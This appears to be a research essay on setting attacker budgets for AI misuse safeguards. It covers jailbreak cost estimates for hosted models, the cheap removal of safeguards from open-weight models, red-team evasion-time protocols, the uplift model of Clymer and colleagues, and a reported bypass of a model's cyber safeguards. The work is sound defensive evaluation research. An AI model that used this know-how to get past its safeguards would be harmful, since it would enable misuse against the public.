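The labels also depend on how well the attacker searches. A cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $581 for an attacker who screens candidates first, which makes the safeguard moderate, but $6,200 for one who doesn't, which makes it strong. Without screening, Grok 4.5 also moves from weak to moderate in all four domains where the team found a jailbreak.

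The $14,200 lower bound for an unsuccessful search is well above the $5,000 limit, so every safeguard that passes the test counts as strong. That includes Grok's biology safeguard, though the team may have found nothing there partly because of the judges' misses.

### Budgets for attacking open-weight models

The largest attacker budgets for misuse come up in discussions of open-weight models. In an online exchange, a commenter objected that researchers who trained models to resist fine-tuning had tested them against fine-tuning on only 10,000 examples. The commenter suggested planning for the open-source community to spend at least $1 million, and for China or a large terrorist group to spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. One of the researchers agreed that the attacks they had tested were tiny.

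A million-dollar budget is more plausible for the open-source community than for a single hobbyist, because many people can contribute time and computing power and share the result. The commenter offered the figure as a judgement, without a calculation.

Tying the budget to the training cost has odd results. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a state's budget would be roughly $800,000 to $8 million for GPT-4 and $2 million to $20 million for Gemini Ultra. The low end for GPT-4 is less than the hobbyists' budget. Retraining a small model like those in *Deep Ignorance* might cost $126,000 to $360,000, which would put a state's budget between $1,300 and $36,000.

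Every state has more money than that. The rule makes more sense as a limit on what a bypass is worth to an attacker who could train an equivalent model instead. The researcher accepted that groups able to train from scratch would be unaffected, but still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone else.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts people who might misuse open-weight models into five financial tiers, with boundaries based on what real attacks cost. These costs range from $75, for the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010, to about $69 million in 2026 dollars, for the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper also compares the tiers with current prices for weapons materials, cyberattacks and AI computing.

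These are the only tiers here based on what attackers spent, but the price of a knife is a poor guide to how much the attacker could have spent. The top tier starts at $10 million and is meant to represent states and groups with nearly the same resources. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group, is a reason not to assume that only governments have budgets of that size.

The taxonomy also counts money beyond the cost of the bypass, because an attacker who spends everything on removing a safeguard may have too little left to use the model well. It cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could process more text on each attempt.

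### What governments and companies specify

Official guidance is less specific about attacker budgets. In its principles for evaluating safeguards, AISI advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent. It says naming the threat actors and any assumptions is also valuable, but it doesn't suggest a budget for any of those actors.

The leading companies have mostly described attackers by skill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" for biology if it would meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a budget, with a threshold for attackers who have low to medium resources. None of these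 thresholds specifies how much money an attacker can spend.

One framework does include an attacker budget indirectly. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for a model that reaches any of its misuse thresholds. SL2 should stop most OC2 attacks, so the promise implies an attacker with up to $10,000. The assessment criticises "generally" as vague and recommends replacing "likely" in RAND's description of SL2 with a probability. But even a precise promise would cover only theft of the model, so the developer could keep it while a customer with an ordinary account jailbreaks the same model.

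### How far apart the tiers are

| Scheme | Lowest sum | Highest sum | What else it fixes | Basis for the sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher keys, 1996 | almost nothing | $300 million | type of chip | rough judgement |
| Common Criteria | none | none | time, skill, knowledge, access, equipment | no sums; points agreed by certifiers |
| Weight theft, OC1 to OC5 | $1,000 | $1 billion | people, time, skill, infrastructure, access | consultation with experts |
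| Safety case for novices | under $30,000 | not covered | little skill, over two weeks' work | none given |
| Leaderboard bands | under $500 (weak) | over $5,000 (strong) | FAR.AI's toolkit | none given |
| Online proposal for open weights | $1 million | 10% of training cost | nothing | a commenter's judgement |
| Open-weight taxonomy | $75 | $69 million | infrastructure, rated separately | costs of past attacks |
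| AISI's principles and company thresholds | none | none | mostly skill, where specified | no sums |

A lone amateur's budget is $400 in the cipher tiers (about twice that in today's money), up to $1,000 in OC1 and up to $30,000 in the safety case. These differences greatly change the estimated delay. If the cost of a $100,000 bypass falls only because of hardware prices, by a factor of 1.4 a year, an amateur with $1,000 can afford it after 13.7 years and one with $30,000 after 3.6 years. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the waits are 3.2 years and about 10 months.

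The novice in the safety case also has three times the budget of the professional in OC2, $30,000 compared with $10,000. If a jailbreak actually cost $14,200, the leaderboard's lower bound, it would exceed the professional's budget but not the novice's. But the budgets measure different things. The $30,000 is all the money the novice has available, whereas the $10,000 is what the professional spends on a single operation. The $300 million in the cipher tiers is the price of a machine that can search for keys continuously for three years.

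"Funded actor" is even less precise. A corporate department in the cipher tiers has $300,000. RAND mentions terrorists among the attackers in OC3, where the limit is $1 million, but Aum Shinrikyo spent $69 million. Both figures can be right, because RAND's is for breaking into a computer network and Aum Shinrikyo's is for an entire weapons programme. An evaluator who used the OC3 limit as the budget of a terrorist group seeking chemical weapons would still be assuming far less than the budget of Aum Shinrikyo, the group that came closest to what the evaluator fears. But nobody knows how much of that budget Aum Shinrikyo would have spent on a jailbreak.

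### Why the tiers may not fit misuse

RAND's report explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access to a model. Someone stealing weights has to get into a guarded organisation, so hacking infrastructure, insiders and agents who can enter buildings are all useful. Eight of the 38 ways to steal weights are feasible only for the two state categories. Jailbreaking a hosted model requires only an account, and altering an open-weight model requires only downloading it, so much of what separates OC4 from OC2 wouldn't help with either.

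The categories also rank all attackers on a single scale, where more money always means more skill, but misuse doesn't follow that pattern. FAR.AI's expert-made jailbreaks worked far more often than its random ones, so an expert with no money may do better than a rich beginner. The type of skill matters too. A professional hacker in OC2 may know nothing about growing bacteria, which would make them a novice in a safety case about biological weapons. The categories fit better when the misuse is a cyberattack, and researchers who model AI-assisted ransomware have already adopted them.

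The main difference between ciphers and AI safeguards is how much the defender gives up by planning for a better-funded attacker. Blaze and colleagues note that 128-bit encryption takes hardly more computing than 40-bit encryption, so there is rarely a reason to use anything weaker. They could plan for an intelligence agency without asking whether one was interested, and misjudging the small business's budget would not have changed their advice. AI developers don't have this option. Anthropic had to replace its prototype classifiers because they were expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests. A developer who plans for an attacker with $300 million when the real one has $30,000 may make the model worse for every other user.

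Cryptographers can also add a margin for error. The search times in the 1996 paper hold only if the cipher has no shortcuts, an assumption that, according to the paper, cryptographers regard as "rash". Many cryptographers therefore recommend keys at least twice as long as resisting a search alone would require. A jailbreak is also a shortcut, but AI developers have no equivalent of a longer key that would reliably make the next jailbreak more expensive to find.

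## How to set a budget that can be defended

Existing tiers give a lone amateur anything from $400 to $30,000, mostly without a reason. An evaluator who picks one of these figures has no answer for a developer who finds it too high or a critic who finds it too low. A derivation gives all of them something specific to disagree about. One could go like this:

1. Name the harm and the route to it. Nobody can say what "chemical misuse" costs, but a specific route comes with things to buy, learn and do, and the model helps with only some of them.
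2. List the kinds of attacker who might take that route, and give evidence that each kind exists. Otherwise the list depends on the author's imagination.
3. Estimate what each kind could spend on the whole project. This is usually far less than everything they own.
4. Estimate how much of that they would spend on getting past the safeguard, since the same money has to pay for equipment, materials and premises.
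5. Record time and skill separately from money, because some attackers have plenty of one and none of the other.
6. Project the result to the end of the period for which the safeguard has to hold. Bypasses tend to get cheaper, so a cost that is high enough on release day may be too low a year later.
7. Add a margin for error, once, at the end. An evaluator who cautiously triples the estimate at four different steps has multiplied it by 81, and nobody who reads the result can tell.
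8. State which attackers could still pay. The safeguard won't stop them, so somebody else has to.

Too much caution has its own cost. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily.

### What the help is worth to an attacker

Most existing tiers omit the fourth step. Their budgets are based on all the money an attacker has, but people rarely spend all their money on one item.

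Two things limit what an attacker will pay for a bypass. One is the purse, meaning the funds left after paying for the rest of the project. The other is the saving, meaning how much more the same help would cost by the next best route, such as hiring a specialist or using a weaker model that has no safeguards. The budget is whichever is smaller:

attacker budget = min(funds − other commitments, cost of next best route − cost of using the model once unlocked)

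Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison in hours. They suggest that experts may not need a complicated risk model if finding a jailbreak clearly takes more time than the answers would save.

The saving is hard to estimate, partly because an attacker can improve a model after unlocking it. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes research at Princeton University on AI agents that solve hacking puzzles. The researchers raised an agent's success rate on one set of puzzles by more than 40% over the baseline, using about $36 of computing (8 hours on a high-end graphics card). They tried five methods, from simple retries to training the model on its own successes.

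Even for an amateur with $1,000, $36 is a small expense, so this result barely affects the attacker's budget. It matters more for estimating how much the model saves the attacker, because an evaluator who tests only the model as released will underestimate how much it can help.

The size of that error depends on the task. It is immediately clear whether an agent has solved a hacking puzzle, so trying again is easy. In a real computer network, a failed attempt can leave traces that affect the next one, and the Princeton team found that the potential for improvement differed significantly between the two situations. In biology, finding out that an answer was wrong might take weeks of laboratory work. Wei calls computing power an "imperfect, but convenient" measure of how far an attacker can get.

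### An attacker with $50,000

Suppose a small group has $50,000 for a project and must spend $30,000 of it on equipment and rent. A hosted model could help with the rest of the project, and getting the same help elsewhere would cost $10,000 more. The group has $20,000 left to spend, but a bypass would save it only $10,000, so it would pay at most $10,000 for one.

The developer wants the safeguard to hold for two years, with a margin of three. If the cost of a bypass falls by a factor of r each year, then today it has to exceed:

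$10,000 × 3 × r²

That is about $59,000 if only hardware gets cheaper (r = 1.4), and $529,000 if training methods also improve (r = 4.2). The table shows the effect of changing one thing about the case.

| Change to the case | Attacker budget | Cost needed today, r = 1.4 | Cost needed today, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $59,000 | $529,000 |
| The group has $100,000 | $10,000 | $59,000 | $529,000 |
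| The group has to spend $45,000 on other things | $5,000 | $29,000 | $265,000 |
| The help is worth $20,000 or more | $20,000 | $118,000 | $1.06 million |
| The safeguard has to hold for six months | $10,000 | $35,000 | $61,000 |
| The safeguard has to hold for four years | $10,000 | $115,000 | $9.3 million |

The rate at which bypasses get cheaper matters most. The second rate is three times the first, which makes a ninefold difference over two years and an 81-fold difference over four. Doubling the group's funds makes no difference, because the saving limits its budget. An evaluator's time is therefore better spent estimating the rate than investigating attackers' funds, although the evidence for the rate is also weak, especially for hosted models.

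The easiest way to reduce this uncertainty is to claim that the safeguards will hold for a shorter period. Over six months, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of only 1.7. The developer of a hosted model could make a six-month claim, then remeasure the cost of bypassing the safeguards and strengthen them if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because the release is permanent.

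Two years may also be longer than necessary, because the saving largely disappears once an equally good open-weight model comes out. For cyberattacks, that has recently taken only a few months.

A margin of three has to cover errors in the measured cost as well as errors in the budget. FAR.AI's median price for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 varied almost eightfold depending on how the attacker screened candidates. If estimates for other models are as sensitive, a margin of three would be too small to cover the measurement error alone.

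### Attackers who don't count their hours

The saving is easy to calculate for a business, which pays for people's time. Suppose the $10,000 in the invented case is 400 hours of work at $25 an hour. An obsessed person with no job may put no dollar value on those hours. They wouldn't pay $10,000 to save them, so their budget in dollars looks close to zero, but they would happily spend the same 400 hours trying to break the safeguard.

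The evaluator should write the budget as a combination, such as "$500, six months of evenings and no laboratory training". To stop this attacker, the safeguard must make a bypass require more money, time or skill than they have. A safeguard that takes $50 and 300 hours to bypass will not stop them, although a company that valued each hour at $25 would put the total cost at $7,550.

The saving from using a model also stops limiting what attackers will spend when they have no other route. Someone who could never make a chemical weapon without a model's help may be willing to spend everything they have to get that help. This describes the novices in many safety cases, so for them the limit is usually how much money they have. The saving is more useful for predicting what competent attackers will do, because they have other ways to get the work done.

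The Aum Shinrikyo cult is the best-known test of whether expense and difficulty deter such attackers at all. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, the cult failed in ten attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it from pursuing biological weapons. Most people who weighed the expense and difficulty against the benefits would have given up earlier.

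The cult's use of sarin, a nerve agent, is also hard to explain as a search for the cheapest route. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) describes the cult's first attack, in 1994, which was aimed at a dormitory housing three judges who were hearing a lawsuit involving the cult. The cult could have stopped three judges for much less than the cost of a chemical weapons programme, so an evaluator who assumed this was its only goal would have set the budget far too low.

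However, the cult apparently turned to chemical weapons because its biological ones didn't work, so even an attacker who ignores most costs may switch to a route that looks easier. The saving can therefore help predict which route such a group will take, but using it to predict how much the group will spend would be risky.

### What past attackers had to spend

Aum Shinrikyo also provides the best evidence about large budgets. Its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The cult was reportedly worth about $1.5 billion in 1995, so after adjusting for inflation, the programme used only around 2% of the cult's wealth. The wealth estimate could be badly wrong, but the comparison still suggests an evaluator shouldn't treat everything a group owns as its budget.

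In 1994 a senior member of the cult reportedly made eight trips to Russia with a budget of $15 million to buy a nuclear bomb. This figure is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, because the cult was trying to pay for a shortcut, and a bypass is also a shortcut. But a finished bomb is worth much more to such a group than advice from a chatbot, so $15 million is more like an upper limit than an estimate.

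The evidence is limited even for this unusually well-studied group. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the cult's biological programme was neglected partly because information was lacking. Much of what researchers now know comes from interviews with former members, some on death row, who were recalling events from years earlier and may have had reasons to make themselves look better.

Setting the budget at the highest sum any attacker is known to have spent is less cautious than it sounds, because there are so few known cases. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum Shinrikyo's and the anthrax letters of 2001. If attackers' budgets all came from the same distribution, the next attacker would have a one in three chance of outspending both, since each of the three would be equally likely to have the largest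 budget. It would take 19 known cases to bring that chance down to one in twenty.

The two cases hardly belong to the same distribution anyway. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the anthrax letters to an American bioweapons researcher who stole a sample from his own laboratory. His employer had already paid for the training, the equipment and the anthrax, so he needed little money himself. An evaluator who looked only at what he spent would conclude that biological attacks are cheap, but someone without his job would have had to spend much more.

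Known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers hear mostly about attackers who got far enough to be noticed. People who gave up because they couldn't afford the equipment left little trace, so the typical would-be attacker is probably poorer than the ones in the records. The records could also underrepresent the richest attackers if money helps them avoid detection.

Even with a good estimate of an attacker's funds, an evaluator would know little about the attacker's skill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", but he thought a trained chemist could follow a recipe. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports some disagreement, since other researchers think all scientific work depends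 on hands-on knowledge. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that an attacker with $1 million can buy the missing skill, because Aum Shinrikyo had both money and scientists and its biological weapons still failed.

Cybercrime offers many more cases. Wei writes that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, brings in more than $1 billion a year. But that is the revenue of a whole industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 gangs share $1 billion. If they all earn the same, each has $1 million. If ten of them take half, those ten have $50 million each and the others have about $500,000. An evaluator has to know which split is closer to the truth, and how much of the revenue a gang has left after paying its members. Revenue figures also leave out everyone who tried and earned nothing, so dividing the total by the number of successful gangs overstates a beginner's budget.

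Cybercriminals fit the argument about savings better than terrorists. A profit-seeking gang should pay for a bypass only if the model adds more to its profits than the bypass costs. An evaluator can therefore estimate a gang's budget from the prices of the services it already buys, without knowing how much money it has.

When there is no good record, evaluators ask experts. Clymer and colleagues would use surveys to estimate how long attackers persist and how many try each year. But experts on biological terrorism all know the same few cases. If ten of them give similar answers after reading the same study of Aum Shinrikyo, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. It would probably help to ask smaller questions that experts can check, such as the price of a piece of equipment or a technician's wages, and to publish the full range of answers.

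### Fitting the threat to the defence

Whoever sets the budget may also be tempted to choose one that the safeguard can withstand. Nuclear security has long had this problem. No private guard force can stop every conceivable attack on a power plant, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. It specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics.

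NRC made the threat more demanding in 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes NRC's process for doing so as generally logical. For each weapon or tactic, NRC's staff considered which groups had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether it was for sale. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. An AI evaluator could collect evidence about attackers in much the same way.

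NRC showed a draft to the nuclear industry, whose trade association objected that some plants didn't have enough land to keep a large vehicle bomb at a safe distance. It also said that defending against one of the proposed weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. NRC's staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and took several weapons off the list. The commissioners removed two more, although the staff had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use them against an American plant. One of those two had turned up in weapons caches in the United States.

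NRC told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what was reasonable to require. GAO didn't prove otherwise, but it criticised NRC for having the same people assess the threat and collect the industry's objections, which created "the appearance" that the threat depended on what plants could afford to defend against. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for private guards, but wanted them to state their criteria.

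NRC (2006) agreed to separate the two jobs but refused to adopt explicit criteria, arguing that they could unduly restrict the commissioners' authority to make decisions.

The US Department of Energy used similar intelligence for its own nuclear sites, but its version of the threat included weapons that NRC had left out. The auditors later recommended a single version for both agencies, and both rejected the idea, according to World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*. NRC argued that the sites differ in type. That could justify protecting some sites more than others, but it doesn't explain why terrorists would have different weapons.

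AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. If a red team finds that a bypass costs $20,000, an attacker budget of $15,000 will seem reasonable because the safeguards would pass. To avoid this bias, people who don't build or pay for the safeguards should estimate the budget and write it down before anyone measures the cost of a bypass. The developer may still decide that the resulting standard is too expensive to meet, but it should announce this as a decision about acceptable risk and not change the budget estimate.

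Defenders can also lower the standard without changing the attacker they plan for. NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), keeps the design basis threat but changes the definition of a successful defence. Plants currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release of radioactive material above a set dose. NRC says this objective would also suit reactors without a conventional core. It estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to drug testing and other rules, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

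Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim of the proposed changes is "simply to save reactor owners money". The NRC's chairman says that the old rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. An AI developer could similarly keep an impressive attacker budget but count only the very worst outcomes as harm. The first step of the procedure, naming the harm, therefore needs as much protection from the developer's interests as the budget does.

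Nuclear regulation also shows how to deal with attackers who can still afford to bypass the safeguards. Since 1967, American plants have not had to defend against an "enemy of the United States", because that is the government's job. NRC officials told the auditors that the rule's drafters had in mind an attack on Florida from Cuba. Limiting a private company's responsibility is sensible, but nobody had defined "enemy" precisely, and the industry argued that some of the proposed weapons belonged in that category. A developer who excludes "state actors" without defining them would create a similar loophole.

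### When no safeguard costs enough

An honest calculation sometimes gives a budget higher than the cost of bypassing any safeguard. Suppose a group would pay $1 million for a model's help because it has no other route. With the same two-year period and threefold margin, a bypass would have to cost $5.9 million today at the slower rate and $53 million at the faster one. Jailbreaking FAR.AI's most resistant models by random search is known only to cost more than about $14,200, and undoing the best safeguards in a small open-weight model costs perhaps $200 in computing.

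The evaluator should then report that the safeguard will not stop this group. The developer can keep the dangerous ability out of the model or offer it only to vetted customers. If the developer releases the model to everyone anyway, something other than the safeguard will have to protect against the group.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks this is the normal situation for sophisticated, well-funded attackers. He calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective", but argues that even in the best case they would only push such attackers towards open-weight models, where they would have to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. He therefore wants governments to concentrate on what happens after the misuse, for example by restricting the materials for chemical and biological weapons and by repairing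 the software that hospitals and power grids depend on.

This argument is quite convincing for cyberattacks, where open-weight models are only months behind, but less so for biology, where the gap may be wider. It is also less convincing just after a big jump in ability.

Even where Rescorla is right about well-funded attackers, a safeguard can still be worthwhile if bypassing it is too expensive for everyone else. There are probably many more aggrieved people with $1,000 than groups with $1 million and a laboratory, and most of those people will not persist as Aum Shinrikyo did. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of all terrorist attacks, and gives the difficulty of carrying out large ones as one reason they are so rare. If difficulty already deters most terrorists, a safeguard that preserves some of that difficulty could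 prevent attacks even though a rich group can bypass it.

Even attackers with small budgets can download open-weight models, so making a hosted model's safeguards too expensive for them to bypass helps only if the hosted model offers something they can't get from a free one.

The same fact makes the budget test easier to pass. If using an open-weight model would cost an attacker only $5,000 more than using the hosted one, after allowing for its worse results, the attacker will pay at most $5,000 for a jailbreak. A safeguard that costs $6,000 to bypass therefore passes the test, but the attacker switches to the open-weight model and continues the misuse.

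## From cost to expected harm

Comparing one cost with one budget only shows whether a safeguard passes or fails. If a bypass costs $5,000 and the attacker has $10,000, the safeguard fails, no matter how many such attackers there are or how likely they are to succeed. The costs that Timm and colleagues calculated have the same limit. We can't tell from a price of $206 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 how much damage the jailbreak would lead to.

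Expected harm is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. To estimate how much of it a safeguard prevents, an evaluator has to know how many attackers have each budget and how much the model would help them. In May 2025, Clymer and five coauthors set out a method for this that measures attackers' budgets in time instead of money. Three of the six work at the AI Security Institute, whose *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the motive for the work, which is that developers need a measure of safeguards on which they can set a threshold for release.

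### How long evasion takes

Experts first choose a set of harmful requests to represent the whole route to a particular harm. Members of a red team then try to get the guarded model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each member's results form an evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

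The shape of the curve matters as well as the total. In a hypothetical example, one red-teamer has no success for 40 hours, then gets the model to answer every request in an afternoon. That red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak. Another needs four hours for each request and is probably starting over each time. At that rate, an attacker who wants 100 answers would need 400 hours.

The rules make the task easier for the red team than it would be for a novice. Red team members can take the requests in any order, and they can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score. A novice has no grader and might waste weeks on a wrong answer. The curves should therefore understate how long a novice would need, as long as the red team is skilled and really trying. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them bonuses for success,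 and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer and would gain from a release.

Account bans need a separate test, because actually banning red-teamers would keep interrupting their search. In the main test, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team can't try. For example, a red-teamer might spend 10 hours on the requests and trigger four bans. If each new account takes 30 hours (again invented), the total is 130 hours. Replacing accounts makes up 120 of those hours, so an error in the estimated time per account matters much more than an error in the time spent jailbreaking.

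Patching causes a similar difficulty because the hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfill every request before the next update, whereas a novice could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore also triggers an update whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests.

### The uplift model

The developer combines the red team's curves into a single distribution and puts it into a model with these inputs:

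- a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers will invest.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who invests time t if the developer doesn't release the assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance if the developer releases the assistant without safeguards.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per week when nothing blocks them.
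- E(r) is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The red team supplies only E(r). Experts estimate everything else, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for p_pre and Q.

The central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down but leave the value of each answer unchanged. Without safeguards, an attacker makes r requests in r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) weeks. This gives the curve for the guarded assistant, p_post:

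p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone who makes five requests a week needs four weeks for 20 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another eight weeks, their chance of success after 12 weeks is what it would have been after four weeks without safeguards. On a graph of chance of success against time, the safeguards shift the curve to the right.

The risk in each situation is the chance of success averaged over all attackers, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage:

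R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R for the guarded assistant minus R without the assistant.

The paper's equation for the risk without the assistant uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where it apparently should use p_none. The paper defines p_none just above but doesn't use it in any equation. This is almost certainly a slip, because the text describes the right calculation. Anyone who copied the equation would find that a guarded assistant never adds risk, and that a safeguard that slows attackers down makes releasing the assistant safer than not releasing it.

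### Three groups of attackers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the safeguard takes eight weeks to evade, and attackers differ in how long they are willing to keep trying.

| Share of attackers | Time invested | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 12 weeks | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 52 weeks | 10% | 20% | 17% |
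| Average | | 0.82% | 2.95% | 1.17% |

The last column needs two assumptions that aren't in the paper. The first is that attackers work unaided when that gives them a better chance. Otherwise the four-week attackers, who would run out of time before the model answered anything, would have a zero chance of success, which is lower than if the assistant had never existed. The second is that the chance of success with the unguarded model rises linearly between 12 and 52 weeks. The most patient attackers have 44 weeks left after evading the safeguard, which is four fifths of the way from 12 to 52, so their chance is four fifths of the way from 5% to 20%, or 17%.

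The unguarded model raises the average chance of success by 2.13 percentage points, and the guarded one by 0.35. At ten attempts a year, the unguarded model leads to one extra success about every five years, and the guarded one to one about every 29 years. All of the guarded model's uplift comes from the most patient 5% of attackers.

The 12-week attackers need eight weeks to bypass the safeguard, which leaves them only four weeks to use the model. That gives them the same 1% chance as 12 weeks without the model, so the safeguard removes all of their uplift. A budget test would still count the safeguard as failing against them, because they have enough time to bypass it.

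The benefit of strengthening the safeguard shrinks quickly. The first eight weeks of evasion time remove 1.78 points of uplift, and the next eight remove only 0.15. Removing the rest would require a safeguard that takes about 27 weeks to evade.

So far the eight weeks have been a one-off delay, as they would be for a universal jailbreak. Suppose instead that every week of work with the model requires two more weeks of evasion. The 12-week attackers still lose eight weeks, but the most patient ones now get only about 17 weeks of work done in a year. That gives them a 7% chance, which is worse than the 10% they have without AI, so the model no longer helps them. Preventing universal jailbreaks therefore matters most against patient attackers, who can easily absorb a one-off delay.

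The uplift estimate also depends on how much attackers differ in skill. If one in ten finds a bypass within an hour and the others need 20 weeks, the average is 18 weeks. Using that average for everyone gives an uplift of 0.16 points, but calculating uplift separately for the two groups and combining the results gives 0.33. Clymer and colleagues are therefore right to keep E(r) as a distribution rather than reduce it to an average.

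### When a universal jailbreak appears

After release, many more people look for ways around the safeguards, and they can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, and keeps the red team working afterwards. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

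A worst-case simulation tests whether one month is enough time for a developer to respond. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and one day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the rate possible without safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attempt takes a long time even with the model's full help. A developer who needs one month to respond therefore has two months to spare.

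Neither figure is evidence about a real system. The authors call the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't affect how many people try, though news of it could easily attract some who had given up.

The safety case is also unclear about when the month begins. It counts from when the developer identifies the risk, but a footnote seems to include the time it takes to notice. The difference matters because a jailbreak can circulate privately. If the developer learns of it after ten weeks and then takes a month to respond, the risk will already have crossed the threshold.

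The printed pseudo-code for the simulation appears to contain another error. In the three-group case, someone who has spent 12 weeks when the jailbreak appears has a 1% chance of success, the same as after four weeks with the unguarded model. Eight weeks later, their chance should be 5%, the same as after 12 weeks with the unguarded model, but the code counts the original 1% twice and gets 6%. If the published graph has the same error, it overstates the risk, and the real wait would be longer than three months.

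Jailbreaks for sale are a particular problem for a method based on time, because a novice who buys one skips most of the work of evading the safeguards. The developer in the example therefore buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford, pays people who report them, and trains the safeguards to stop them. Most of the benefit comes from the training, since a seller can keep selling the same jailbreak until it stops working. However, the purchases reward criminals for finding more jailbreaks.

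A recent case suggests how quickly a developer can respond. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards, and it imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

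The whole response took less than a month, so the one-month rule seems achievable, at least for a narrow bypass and under government pressure. But the uplift model would probably not have justified a suspension. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

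### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that a developer can choose inputs that make the errors overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. That seems reasonable for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, but much less so for a cyberattack. A developer could include shorter attempts in the calculation, but would then have less time to respond to a jailbreak.

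Clymer and colleagues' model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. The model covers only efficacy uplift. Suppose that releasing the guarded assistant in the three-group case leads to 50% more attempts. For every 100 original attempts, the expected number of successes then rises from 0.82 to 1.76, an uplift of 0.94 instead of 0.35. To account for this by overstating the number of attempts, the developer would have to set it almost three times too high.

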